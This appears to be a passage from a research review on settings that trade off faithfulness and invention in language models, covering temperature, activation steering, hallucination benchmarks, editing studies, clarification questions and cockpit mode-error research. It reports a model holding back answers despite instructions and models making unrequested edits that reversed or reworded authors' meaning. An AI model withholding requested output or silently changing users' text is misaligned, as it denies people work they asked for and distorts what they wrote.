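*P*(*C_i*) is the probability of the group of continuations with meaning *i*. If all ten continuations express the same idea, *H* is 0. If there are two ideas with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, *H* is 0.33, and if they are equally likely, it is 0.69. Rewording an idea does not change *H*. Tan and colleagues found that *H* rose with temperature across the models, but temperature had no discernible link with how well finished solutions worked.

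Researchers first used this quantity, called semantic entropy, to detect hallucination. If a question has one right answer, a model that spreads its probability over several meanings is probably unsure. Tan and colleagues treat the same spread on an open-ended task as creative range. Raising the temperature widens the spread in both cases, and whether that is an improvement depends only on the task.

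A wider spread of outputs also helps only someone who sees more than one of them. If the lawyer asks for five separate attempts at an argument, a higher temperature should make them differ more, and she can discard the bad ones. If she asks for one edited paragraph, she can't compare it with the alternatives, so a "creativity" setting that only raises the temperature mostly makes the result less predictable.

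### Changing the model from inside

Other controls act on the model's internal computation instead of on the final sampling step. Glazer and colleagues used two of them to test whether creativity and factual error depend on the same mechanisms in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their component experiment used a form of ablation, which means disabling part of a system to see what it contributes. Neutralising parts that help with stories improved factual answers.

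A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token as it passes up the stack. Glazer and colleagues treated each attention head and each quarter of a block as a component. They divided the blocks because removing a whole one damaged the model's writing. They then calculated each component's average output on reference text. Substituting that average keeps the component's typical contribution but stops it from responding to the text at hand. They ranked every component on two creativity tests and combined the rankings to pick the ten that mattered most for stories. They replaced the outputs of these ten with their averages, one component at a time, while the model answered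 2,000 questions from each of two factual sets, and did the same with 200 random components for comparison.

With one attention head neutralised, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. However, Glazer and colleagues report factual gains only for those of the top ten components that clearly beat the random ones. Their evidence therefore shows that some components serve both purposes, but does not establish how many of the ten do.

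The second method, activation steering, changes the activations directly. Glazer and colleagues took 50 sets of three words and asked for two stories from each set, one with an instruction to be unconventional and one without. They averaged the activations over each group of stories and subtracted one average from the other. The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations that leads from ordinary stories towards unconventional ones. While the model writes, the software can add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at every token:

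$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive *α* pushes the model towards creativity and a negative one pushes it away. Of the settings in the experiments, *α* comes closest to a slider between faithfulness and invention, and changing it affected both. At *α* = 2, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 50.2 to 44.0 per cent in one model and from 45.0 to 33.8 per cent in the other. At *α* = −2, accuracy rose to 54.2 and 50.0 per cent, while the stories became about a quarter less surprising by the study's measure.

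Steering towards creativity greatly reduced accuracy for a small gain in surprise. The model that fell to 33.8 per cent lost a quarter of its accuracy, while its stories became only 5 per cent more surprising. At *α* = 1.5, both models answered fewer questions correctly and wrote slightly less surprising stories than they did with no steering.

Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination direction from the activations behind right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, and compared it with the creativity direction. The cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. These values are high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but they correspond to angles of about 42 and 46 degrees, so a good part of each direction is independent of the other. In principle, a control could act on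 that part.

For comparison, the researchers measured the direction between positive and negative film reviews, which should have been unrelated to creativity or hallucination. Its similarity to both was close to zero in Llama, but in Qwen it was −0.46 with creativity and −0.39 with hallucination. Directions for supposedly unrelated qualities can evidently align to some extent in Qwen, so the figure of 0.74 is less striking than it first appears.

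Glazer and colleagues point out that their two models are similar in size, that their factual tests needed only short answers, and that they studied mainly creative writing. They don't know whether larger models work the same way. They still conclude that reducing hallucination by changing the parts of a model linked to creativity will also reduce its creativity to some extent, and they suggest that future designs might separate the two kinds of computation more.

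### Reducing hallucination by other means

That conclusion applies only to interventions on the shared parts. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* tested three established methods for reducing hallucination, which intervene at different points.

In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, subtracts an early layer's next-token scores from the final layer's, which boosts tokens whose scores rise between the two layers. The third method grounded the model's answers in retrieved documents.

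The experiment tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, models solved 199 programming problems, and a program scored for novelty if it used techniques absent from about 30 human solutions. In the second, models wrote stories under a growing list of constraints, and stories scored higher if they repeated fewer of their own word sequences. The table shows how much the method changed each model's scores.

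| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher for the smallest model, 2–4% higher for two others, mixed for Mistral 7B | About 2–8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | About 2–8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher, depending on the model | Not tested |

None of the methods much changed the share of programs that worked and obeyed the constraints, or the equivalent score for stories. So Chain of Verification added variety without making the models much worse at the task.

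These are small changes on imperfect measures. A program can earn novelty credit for an unusual technique even if it fails, and a story can avoid repeating phrases without containing a new idea. The flat result for retrieval may not apply to retrieval in general, because the system fetched technical tutorials that were often irrelevant to the problems, which were written as little stories. The paper also reports no scores for factual accuracy. Earlier research supports the claim that the three methods reduce hallucination, but this experiment does not show how much they reduced it here, or whether the method that raised novelty also removed the most errors.

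The paper suggests that Chain of Verification raises novelty because its questions lead the model to reconsider its first approach, but it did not test this. It also found that early layers predicted creative output better than later ones, so DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's scores, may remove some of what produces novelty.

The researchers then tried the reverse, boosting the five layers that best predicted creative programs and suppressing the five that predicted them worst. Novelty rose in the Llama and Qwen models, and the share of correct programs did not fall. But the adjustment failed on Qwen when they chose the layers using Llama's programs. Only somebody with access to a model's internals could offer such a control, and they would have to rebuild it for each new model.

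### Novel connections that must be true

Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that requires answers to be both novel and accurate. Their benchmark, CREATE, has 931 questions about how two things are connected. For example, how is the racing driver Sebastian Vettel connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet? One possible answer is that Vettel drove for the Toro Rosso team, as did Max Verstappen, who is Piquet's partner. The model lists as many of these chains as it can.

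The score, called creative utility, rewards a chain for being specific and for differing from the others on the list. Sharing a racing team counts for more than sharing a nationality, because fewer people do it, and a chain is only as specific as its least specific link. A chain with a false link normally scores zero. This is close to what the lawyer might want from "strengthen the argument", which is a set of different, true points that she had not thought of.

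Wadhwa and colleagues also varied how strict the factual requirement was, from accepting every well-formed chain to accepting only chains in which every link was true. Creative utility fell as the cutoff rose because the filter removes chains from a list the model has already written, and removing chains can never raise the total. The drop is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

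With no factual filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, followed by GPT-5.5, with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b close behind. Under the strictest filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 still led, but the open-weight models fell well behind. Much of the weaker models' apparent creativity had come from false connections. An evaluation without a factual check would not have revealed this, and a user who judged the models by the length and variety of their lists might not have noticed it.

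A model can also be too cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest among the leading models, partly because it tended to hold back connections that might be false, despite instructions to offer them. The maker sets this default caution through training, and here it kept both true and false connections from users.

The factual filter made a similar mistake. It relied on another model's judgement of each link, and one of the researchers checked 346 of those judgements by searching the web. The judge caught 94 per cent of the false links, but 48 per cent of the links it rejected were true. Many of its errors concerned little-known people and things. A deployer that adds an automatic fact-checker to a product could therefore remove some of the most useful additions along with the inventions, because such a checker is likely to reject obscure but real precedents.

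Adding the words "be creative" to the request changed the scores very little. Asking the model for a different answer after its first one worked better, and running the original request several times and combining the results worked better still. Both methods use more computing time, and neither involves instructing the model to give less weight to the truth.

### Following the text or the model's memory

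Temperature and creativity steering do not address whether the model should follow the supplied text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, a choice that matters for faithfulness. The lawyer may quote a contract whose wording differs from the standard form the model learned. She needs the contract's wording, even if the standard form is better drafted.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to control whether a model answers from the text it is given or from its own knowledge. They gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, then asked where Paris is and told them which source to use. After further training on this task, models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families answered as instructed 85 to 95 per cent of the time. In each model, they then found a single direction in the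 activations of one layer that controlled which source the model used. Shifting the activations along this direction also changed which source the models used in versions without the further training.

This is a more promising basis for a setting than temperature, because it corresponds to a choice users can understand. But it settles only conflicts between the document and the model's memory. When the document doesn't contain an answer, the model has to detect that it is missing.

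Roig's results show that models can be almost equally good at finding facts in documents but differ widely in how often they invent answers. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored 91 and 90 per cent at finding facts that the documents contained. When the documents contained no answer, GLM invented one 3 per cent of the time and Llama 50 per cent of the time. A switch labelled "use only my documents" could work well in tests on questions that the documents answer and still fail badly on questions that they don't. A deployer would have to test both kinds of question before offering it.

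### What a single slider could do

If a deployer uses a slider that runs from "precise" to "creative" to set a model's temperature, answers will be more repeatable at the "precise" end and more varied at the "creative" end. But most current models will make about as many factual errors at either end, so the label would mislead a user who chose "precise" to avoid made-up cases.

Steering would give the slider a greater effect on errors, at least in small models. But the steering results do not form a smooth scale, so a user who moved the slider three-quarters of the way towards "creative" could get a model that was worse at both jobs. The deployer would have to test every position and offer only the useful ones. It would also have to retest whenever it changed models, because the best temperature differs between models and steering that works in one may fail in another.

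These experiments support letting the maker and the deployer choose technical settings, since a user sees too few results to learn what a temperature of 0.4 does. The experiments give the maker and the deployer no such advantage in deciding what the settings are for. Even a well-tested slider has only one dimension, so the lawyer could not use it to ask for a new argument and exact quotations at the same time.

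## Experiments on models: whether they can tell which of the two is wanted

When the instructions, the settings and the request all leave open whether a user wants faithfulness or invention, the model acts on its guess about what the user wants. This works only if the model usually guesses right and can then do what it guessed. Most experiments give the model an explicit task and measure how well it keeps to it, so they show how well it could do after a correct guess but don't test the guessing itself.

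### Requests with several conditions

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for an answer that departs from the request, even if everything in it is true. The model may omit part of the request, as when a user asks for Spanish explorers and GPT-4o includes Magellan, who was born in Portugal. Or it may misinterpret the request by responding to something that isn't there, as when a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes a summary anyway.

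Their benchmark, FAITHQA, has 20,068 problems. To test for omission, it sets factual questions and creative tasks with several conditions, such as a four-stanza poem with exactly seven words in each line. To test for misinterpretation, it sets tasks that need two or three texts and leaves one of them out. A good answer points out the gap or declines. GPT-4o does the scoring. It splits each request into separate conditions, weights them by importance, and checks which ones the answer meets:

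$$\text{score} = 10 \times \frac{\text{weight of the conditions met}}{\text{weight of all the conditions}}$$

Hao and colleagues tested seven models, none newer than mid-2024, on samples of 150 questions. The table shows how often the models' answers were perfect, meaning they scored 10.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 | Range, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20–57% |
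| Stories | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8–38% |
| Poems | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7–60% |
| Evaluating a response, one text missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 7–29% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 7–22% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 4–11% |

The creative scores are weak evidence of whether a model can tell when to invent. Models often got the number of words or the final letter wrong, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the way models split text into tokens. They also report that more conditions led to worse answers, but this did not hold for every model. On history questions with more than four conditions, GPT-4o's rate of perfect answers fell from 70 to 43 per cent, while Llama 3 70B's rose from 52 to 63 per cent.

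The tasks with a missing text are closer to the lawyer's problem, because the model has to recognise that its sources don't contain what the request seems to call for. In some answers, the model made up the missing article and treated it as real. In others, it said the article was hypothetical and carried on, which is still invention but at least tells the user.

A fact-checker would miss many of the omissions. Depending on the topic and difficulty, 84 to 98 per cent of Llama 3 8B's imperfect answers to factual questions were accurate but answered a slightly different question.

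### Tailoring a document to a purpose

A request to tailor a résumé to a job advertisement resembles "improve this paragraph of my brief". The applicant wants the strongest case that her career supports, and a model can easily go beyond it. *Grounded Optimization* tested this with 25 made-up résumés and five advertisements, most of them designed to lead the model to invent experience. Four programs compared each new résumé with the original to detect technologies that did not exist at the time of the job, cloud services the original did not mention, lost bullet points, and changed employers or job titles.

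| Model, at temperature 0 | Detected incidents per résumé, no safeguards | With all five safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.36 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.44 | 0.12 |

Most of the incidents without safeguards involved cloud services. In one, a job that used Amazon's services became one that used Microsoft's. The safeguards included written instructions not to invent, a list of technology release dates, and a program that restored the original text whenever it found a cloud provider the original didn't mention.

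The paper warns that this last safeguard shares its code with the program that counted cloud-service incidents. Anything the code recognises is removed before the count begins, and anything it misses is not counted, so the count must be zero whether or not the safeguard works. For technologies that did not yet exist, a separate detector found 7, 20 and 19 incidents in the three models without safeguards and one in each with them.

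The written instructions alone removed all 62 incidents detected in GPT-4.1-nano's résumés. The shared code cannot explain this result, because the cloud-service safeguard was switched off. The result suggests that the model could keep to the source when told to, but did not infer that it should. The paper says the instructions are not enough for weaker models or higher temperatures, although it tested them on their own only with this model at temperature 0.

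None of the four programs checked for invented achievements, such as a claim to have cut a system's delays by 90 per cent, so a count of zero does not rule them out. Such achievements are the nearest equivalent of an invented precedent.

### Restating data that contradict the model

The lawyer's paragraph might contain a false date that she wants left alone. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models restate false data as faithfully as true data. They took facts about Czech and Slovak places, people and events, then replaced names and dates with other real ones to make false versions, and with made-up ones to make fictional versions. They asked nine open-weight models to turn the data into sentences in four languages, using only what they were given.

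Another model, Kimi K3, rated the sentences' faithfulness from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. For the largest models, the averages were 4.94, 4.92 and 4.92. Adding an instruction to treat the data as authoritative hardly changed the scores.

Even this small difference may come from the scoring. On a sample that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual data but only 0.16 for counterfactual data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a judge whose scores matched people's less closely, put the gap between factual and counterfactual data at 0.18 points, more than three times Kimi's figure. A company that relied on DeepSeek's scores could have concluded that its model resists false data when the gap came largely from the judge.

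The models often failed to recognise that the data were false. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to sort the data into factual, fictional and counterfactual, the best model was right 54 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent for guessing. But the largest models were almost as faithful to data they had classified as counterfactual (4.92) as to data they had classified as factual (4.94). In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the true one, 1620. Overall, current models seem able to keep to a source they have reason to doubt, provided the task is only to restate it.

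### Changes that nobody asked for

Editing gives a model more room to depart from the source. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with the students' own revisions. They asked three small commercial models to edit the same first drafts, sometimes telling them to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

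When told to "correct only the grammar", the models increased the use of adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent and cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. The students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5 per cent. In the main comparison, the models also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of which concerned content, so the grammar instruction was not their only guidance. The comments do not fully explain the changes, because the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out.

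Larger models also change style without being asked. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. Whether asked to "improve" the stories or only to "rewrite" them, the models used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns and more long words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third. The revised stories stayed close to the originals on a general measure of meaning, but such a measure can easily miss a changed date.

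*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much models damaged longer documents from 52 professional fields. Each model had to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a set of accounts by type of expense and merging it again. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference in content counted as damage. The three best of 19 models preserved 94 to 97 per cent of the content after one such round trip, but only 72 to 81 per cent after ten.

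A few round trips, each lowering the score by at least ten points, accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss, so a user who checked only one or two edits could easily miss the problem. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept it but got it wrong. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After ten round trips, it preserved 91 per cent of documents with about 1,000 tokens but only 60 per cent of those with 10,000. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably do better, since GPT-5.4 scored 72 per cent where GPT-4o, from 16 months before, scored only 15.

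A deployer could have a second model check each edit, but it may miss small changes. The lawyer wrote that silence "may amount to consent", and an edit that dropped "may" would commit her to a stronger claim. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one such change in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, but 60 of 77 when the surrounding text had also been reworded. In one case it noted a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage. When given a short checklist with instructions to look for changes in certainty and frequency, it wrongly approved only 1 of 78. The checklist also worked well for two of the other models, but Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80.

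Some unrequested changes are necessary, however. If the lawyer corrects the date of notice, a later phrase such as "eleven days after notice" may become wrong. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) changed one fact in each of a set of synthetic scientific papers and tested whether models updated the sentences that depended on it. The five systems made between 15 and 71 per cent of the necessary changes to sentences that only implied the old fact. A rule against changing anything outside the requested edit would leave such errors in place.

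Showing each change separately would help with both problems. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to suggest self-contained edits that a user can accept or reject one at a time. A user who reads the suggestions then makes the choice herself.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that is unsure can ask the lawyer whether she wants only better wording or new arguments as well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes the usual way to value such a question, which is to weigh its cost against the improvement its answer makes possible. The decision model from the theory section gives a rule for when to ask. Let *p* now be the chance that this particular user wants invention, and let *q* be the cost of interrupting her. Without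 asking, the assistant expects to lose *pL₂* if it stays faithful and (1 − *p*)*L₁* if it invents. If she will answer correctly, it should ask when

$$q < \min\{\,pL_2,\ (1-p)L_1\,\}$$

With *L₁* = 100, *L₂* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, the assistant should ask whenever *p* is between 10 and 99.9 per cent, which covers nearly every ambiguous request. If *q* is 0.5, the range is 50 to 99.5 per cent. If *q* equals *L₂*, the assistant should never ask, because the user can see a plain edit and request more as easily as answer a question.

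*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when the wording of an instruction was ambiguous. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generated clarifying questions more often. When people did ask, they tended to act first and then check that they had done the right thing. An editing tool could likewise make a light edit and then offer to strengthen the argument.

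Tests of when models ask questions often give them a hint. In part of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the prompt warned the model that critical information might be missing and told it to ask the user. This can show whether a model asks good questions, but not whether it would notice an ambiguity without the warning. *LHAW* (2026) penalises questions already answered in the request, and sets of three or more questions that help too little to justify their number.

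Questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. For half the participants, an AI assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed the answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one.

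People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, against 81 in the other group. They accepted 76 per cent of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61 per cent in the other group, and 52 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with 39 per cent. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations they received fitted their preferences better. But the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed recommendations was about the same in both groups, so the questions did not make people better at telling them apart.

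People who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the flawed recommendations when the flaw was in a part that a question had covered, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. So a lawyer who has just told the assistant that she wants new arguments may check those arguments less closely, even though an invented precedent would be in them.

### The error rate that inference would have to meet

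None of these experiments measures how often a model invents when the user wanted faithfulness but the request did not make that clear. A deployer could measure this by collecting ambiguous requests from its own users, recording what each user wanted, and running the model on the requests without that information. The deployer would need to report unwanted invention separately from unwanted caution.

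Let *f* be the share of users wanting faithfulness for whom the model invents, and *h* the share of users wanting invention from whom it holds back. Guessing loses (1 − *p*)*L₁f* + *pL₂h* per request, where *p* is again the share of all users who want invention. This is less than the faithful default's loss of *pL₂* when

$$f < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{L_2}{L_1}\cdot(1-h)$$

The earlier limit of about 8 per cent assumed that *f* and *h* were equal. The table instead assumes that the model wrongly holds back 30 per cent of the time, and keeps *L₂* at 1. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit, the model would have to handle the number of requests in the last column, all from users who wanted faithfulness, without an unwanted invention.

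| *p* | *L₁* | Highest acceptable *f* | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.63% | about 475 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.07% | about 4,300 |

The last row best fits a legal or medical tool, where an invention can do great harm and many users want none. Inferring what users want would be safe there only if the model invented for fewer than about one in a thousand of those who wanted faithfulness, including cases where it guessed correctly and invented anyway. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, the largest models added unsupported information to six or seven in every thousand outputs, although they were told to use only the data supplied.

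## Human-factors research: errors about which mode a machine is in

A switch between "wording only" and "strengthen the argument" helps the lawyer only if she knows which setting is on and what it does. In the main example of the decision model, the switch beat a faithful default only if she made mode errors on fewer than about 7 per cent of requests. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such errors in text editors and aircraft cockpits. Their results help to explain why people lose track of a setting, but they do not supply an error rate for editing tools.

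### From text editors to autopilots

A machine has modes if the same input has different effects depending on the machine's state. Some early text editors had an insert mode, in which pressing a letter key typed the letter, and a command mode, in which the same key might move the cursor or delete a line. A user who forgot which mode was active could try to type a sentence and run a series of commands instead.

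The psychologist Donald Norman classed mode errors as slips. According to *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), a slip happens when a person intends the right thing but the result doesn't match the intention. The user of the text editor knows what she wants to write and presses the correct keys for the mode she thinks she is in. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises Norman's remedy as making the machine's state clear to the user.

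Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that cockpits require a broader idea, mode awareness, which is a person's ability to track what a machine is doing and anticipate what it will do next. The early text editors changed mode only when the user told them to, but an autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a programmed altitude, or to stop it from entering an unsafe condition. A pilot can lose mode awareness without touching anything, and the resulting error may be a failure to step in.

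Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, gives an example from a Boeing 737 captain's report. The autopilot was turning the aircraft to an assigned heading when turbulence from another plane changed the autopilot's mode. Neither pilot noticed the change until an air traffic controller corrected them, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course.

A pilot's own action can also activate a mode unexpectedly. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the aircraft entered a mode called "open descent", where the engines idled and the autopilot ignored programmed altitude limits. Selecting a lower altitude could activate this mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. They infer that the pilot did not realise he was that close. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

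### A simulator study of 20 pilots

Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had experience flying the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control.

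The aircraft had a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems they had found in an earlier survey and while watching pilots train. They gave the pilots routine tasks, simulated a failure, and asked them during quiet moments what the system was doing and what it would do next.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and changes of mode.

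| Question | Fully correct, of 20 | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| How would you abort the takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 | Leaving the automatic throttle on (16 pilots) |
| Which two key indications will appear during takeoff? | 5 | Naming only one (12 pilots) |
| At what altitude does the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, become available? | 5 | Knowing that it depended on altitude, but not the figure (8 pilots) |
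| How can you leave the automatic approach mode? | 3 | Suggesting at least one method that would not work (14 pilots) |

The takeoff question depended on a change of mode at 64 knots. Below that speed, the automatic throttle pushes the engines towards takeoff power, and if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, the pilot can position them by hand. Three of the 16 pilots who left out disconnecting the throttle realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two others said they would hold the levers back just in case. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

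The approach mode steers the aircraft along radio beams to the runway. A pilot may have to leave this mode quickly if a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no working method of leaving it, and another seven mixed working methods with useless ones. Six wrongly expected that pressing the approach button again would turn the mode off.

Sarter and Woods also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft's descent, which made the corresponding symbols vanish from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, so the disappearance of a symbol was evidently a poor warning.

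Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to activate a mode that would fly to a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not remove the gaps in pilots' knowledge, and many pilots did not realise they had them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can work around a gap for years by using a few familiar methods, because the situations that would expose it are rare. Poor feedback from the system also gives them little chance to correct a mistaken belief.

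The evidence for this overconfidence is only suggestive, because Sarter and Woods compared the pilots' performance with answers to earlier surveys and did not have these 20 pilots rate their own knowledge before the flight. The pilots were also asked about an aborted takeoff instead of having to perform one, so some who answered wrongly might have coped with a real one. And because the scenario concentrated on known problems, its failure rates are weak evidence of how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights. The study does show that professionals can use a system competently every day without understanding what it will do in unusual conditions.

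### Three sources of confusion

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in that mode, and not predicting what the next mode change will do. In the simulator, 13 of the 16 pilots who would have left the automatic throttle on did not understand how it behaves during takeoff. The other three understood this but did not apply it to the aborted takeoff. Pilots who could not name the takeoff indications had trouble predicting mode changes.

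The three problems need different remedies. A clear label can show the lawyer that her editing tool is set to "strengthen the argument", but not whether that setting permits new precedents or whether the tool will return to "wording only" when she opens another document.

Degani and colleagues define a mode as a system's manner of behaviour. A component can be in only one mode at a time, but a complex system has several components, so its full state is a list, or vector, of their active modes. If component *i* has *kᵢ* modes, the number of possible combinations is

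$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots \times k_n$$

According to a 2004 Boeing paper cited by Rosenkrans, a typical airliner had about 25 modes, divided among thrust, sideways steering and vertical control. If each group had eight modes, there would be 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, although the system's rules would exclude many. An editing tool with two settings for style, two for adding arguments and three for its sources would have 12 combinations, not counting any settings the deployer had hidden from the user.

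### The crash of Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) closely analyses how the crew might have confused two modes.

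In the autopilot's vertical speed mode, the pilot set a descent rate in feet per minute, and in its flight path angle mode, he set a descent angle in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and the pilot switched between them with a separate button some distance from the knob. The window left off the last two digits of a vertical speed, so "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute and "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees.

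According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the captain had told his co-pilot before the descent that the correct angle was 3.3 degrees. At the normal approach speed, this required a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. The Commission of Investigation did not conclude that the captain had entered 33 in the wrong mode, although the figures are consistent with that.

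| Point | Finding of the Commission |
|---|---|
| The aircraft descended at about four times the proper rate, and the crew did not correct it | Established |
| Vertical speed mode was active | Almost certain |
| The crew confused the modes or entered the wrong value | Quite probable |
| The autopilot's control unit malfunctioned | Very improbable |
| The design of the controls caused the crew's error | Could not show a direct link |

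Later accounts often present the mode error with more certainty. The FAA describes it as "highly probable", and a safety website quoted by Rosenkrans states it as fact.

The crew had several chances to notice the steep descent. Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They spoke little and left out many of the required checks. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, apparently because the aircraft was going too fast, but gave no sign of asking why it was. Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system. The Commission calculated that one would have sounded 18 seconds before impact and thought it highly likely that the crew would have responded.

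The display made the problem harder to see. The numbers in the window were three times the size of the letters that identified the mode. After a mode change, a box appeared around the mode label on the main flight display for ten seconds, but that display did not show the descent rate or angle the pilots had chosen.

The crash alone is weak evidence against the design, because so many other things went wrong. The Commission of Investigation had better evidence from other flights. Pilots training on the A320 made many errors of this type, and enough occurred in regular service to concern the investigators. The Commission recommended an unambiguous display, and the window later showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300". The two modes then looked different where the pilot was already looking, so he didn't have to rely on a small label.

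### Feedback, consent and choosing the level of automation

*The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) tested ways to remind people which mode a text editor was in. Participants used either the keyboard or a foot pedal to switch between inserting text and giving commands, with or without a visual signal of the mode. Both the pedal and the visual signal reduced errors, but the pedal worked better. A second experiment compared a pedal that people had to hold down with one that stayed down by itself. Holding the pedal down gave people a clearer sense of the mode, so part of the pedal's benefit came from having to keep the mode active.

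An editing tool could use the same principle by adding new material for a single request and then returning to "wording only". The lawyer would not have to remember a choice she made an hour ago. But a pedal only makes people aware of a mode they are holding active themselves, so it would not help if the deployer changed what the mode did.

Pilots often miss visual signals that a machine has changed mode on its own. Rosenkrans reports Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though a green box highlighted each one. He also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from the intended flight path. The experiment was small, but it is a strong reason not to assume that an on-screen notice will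 be enough.

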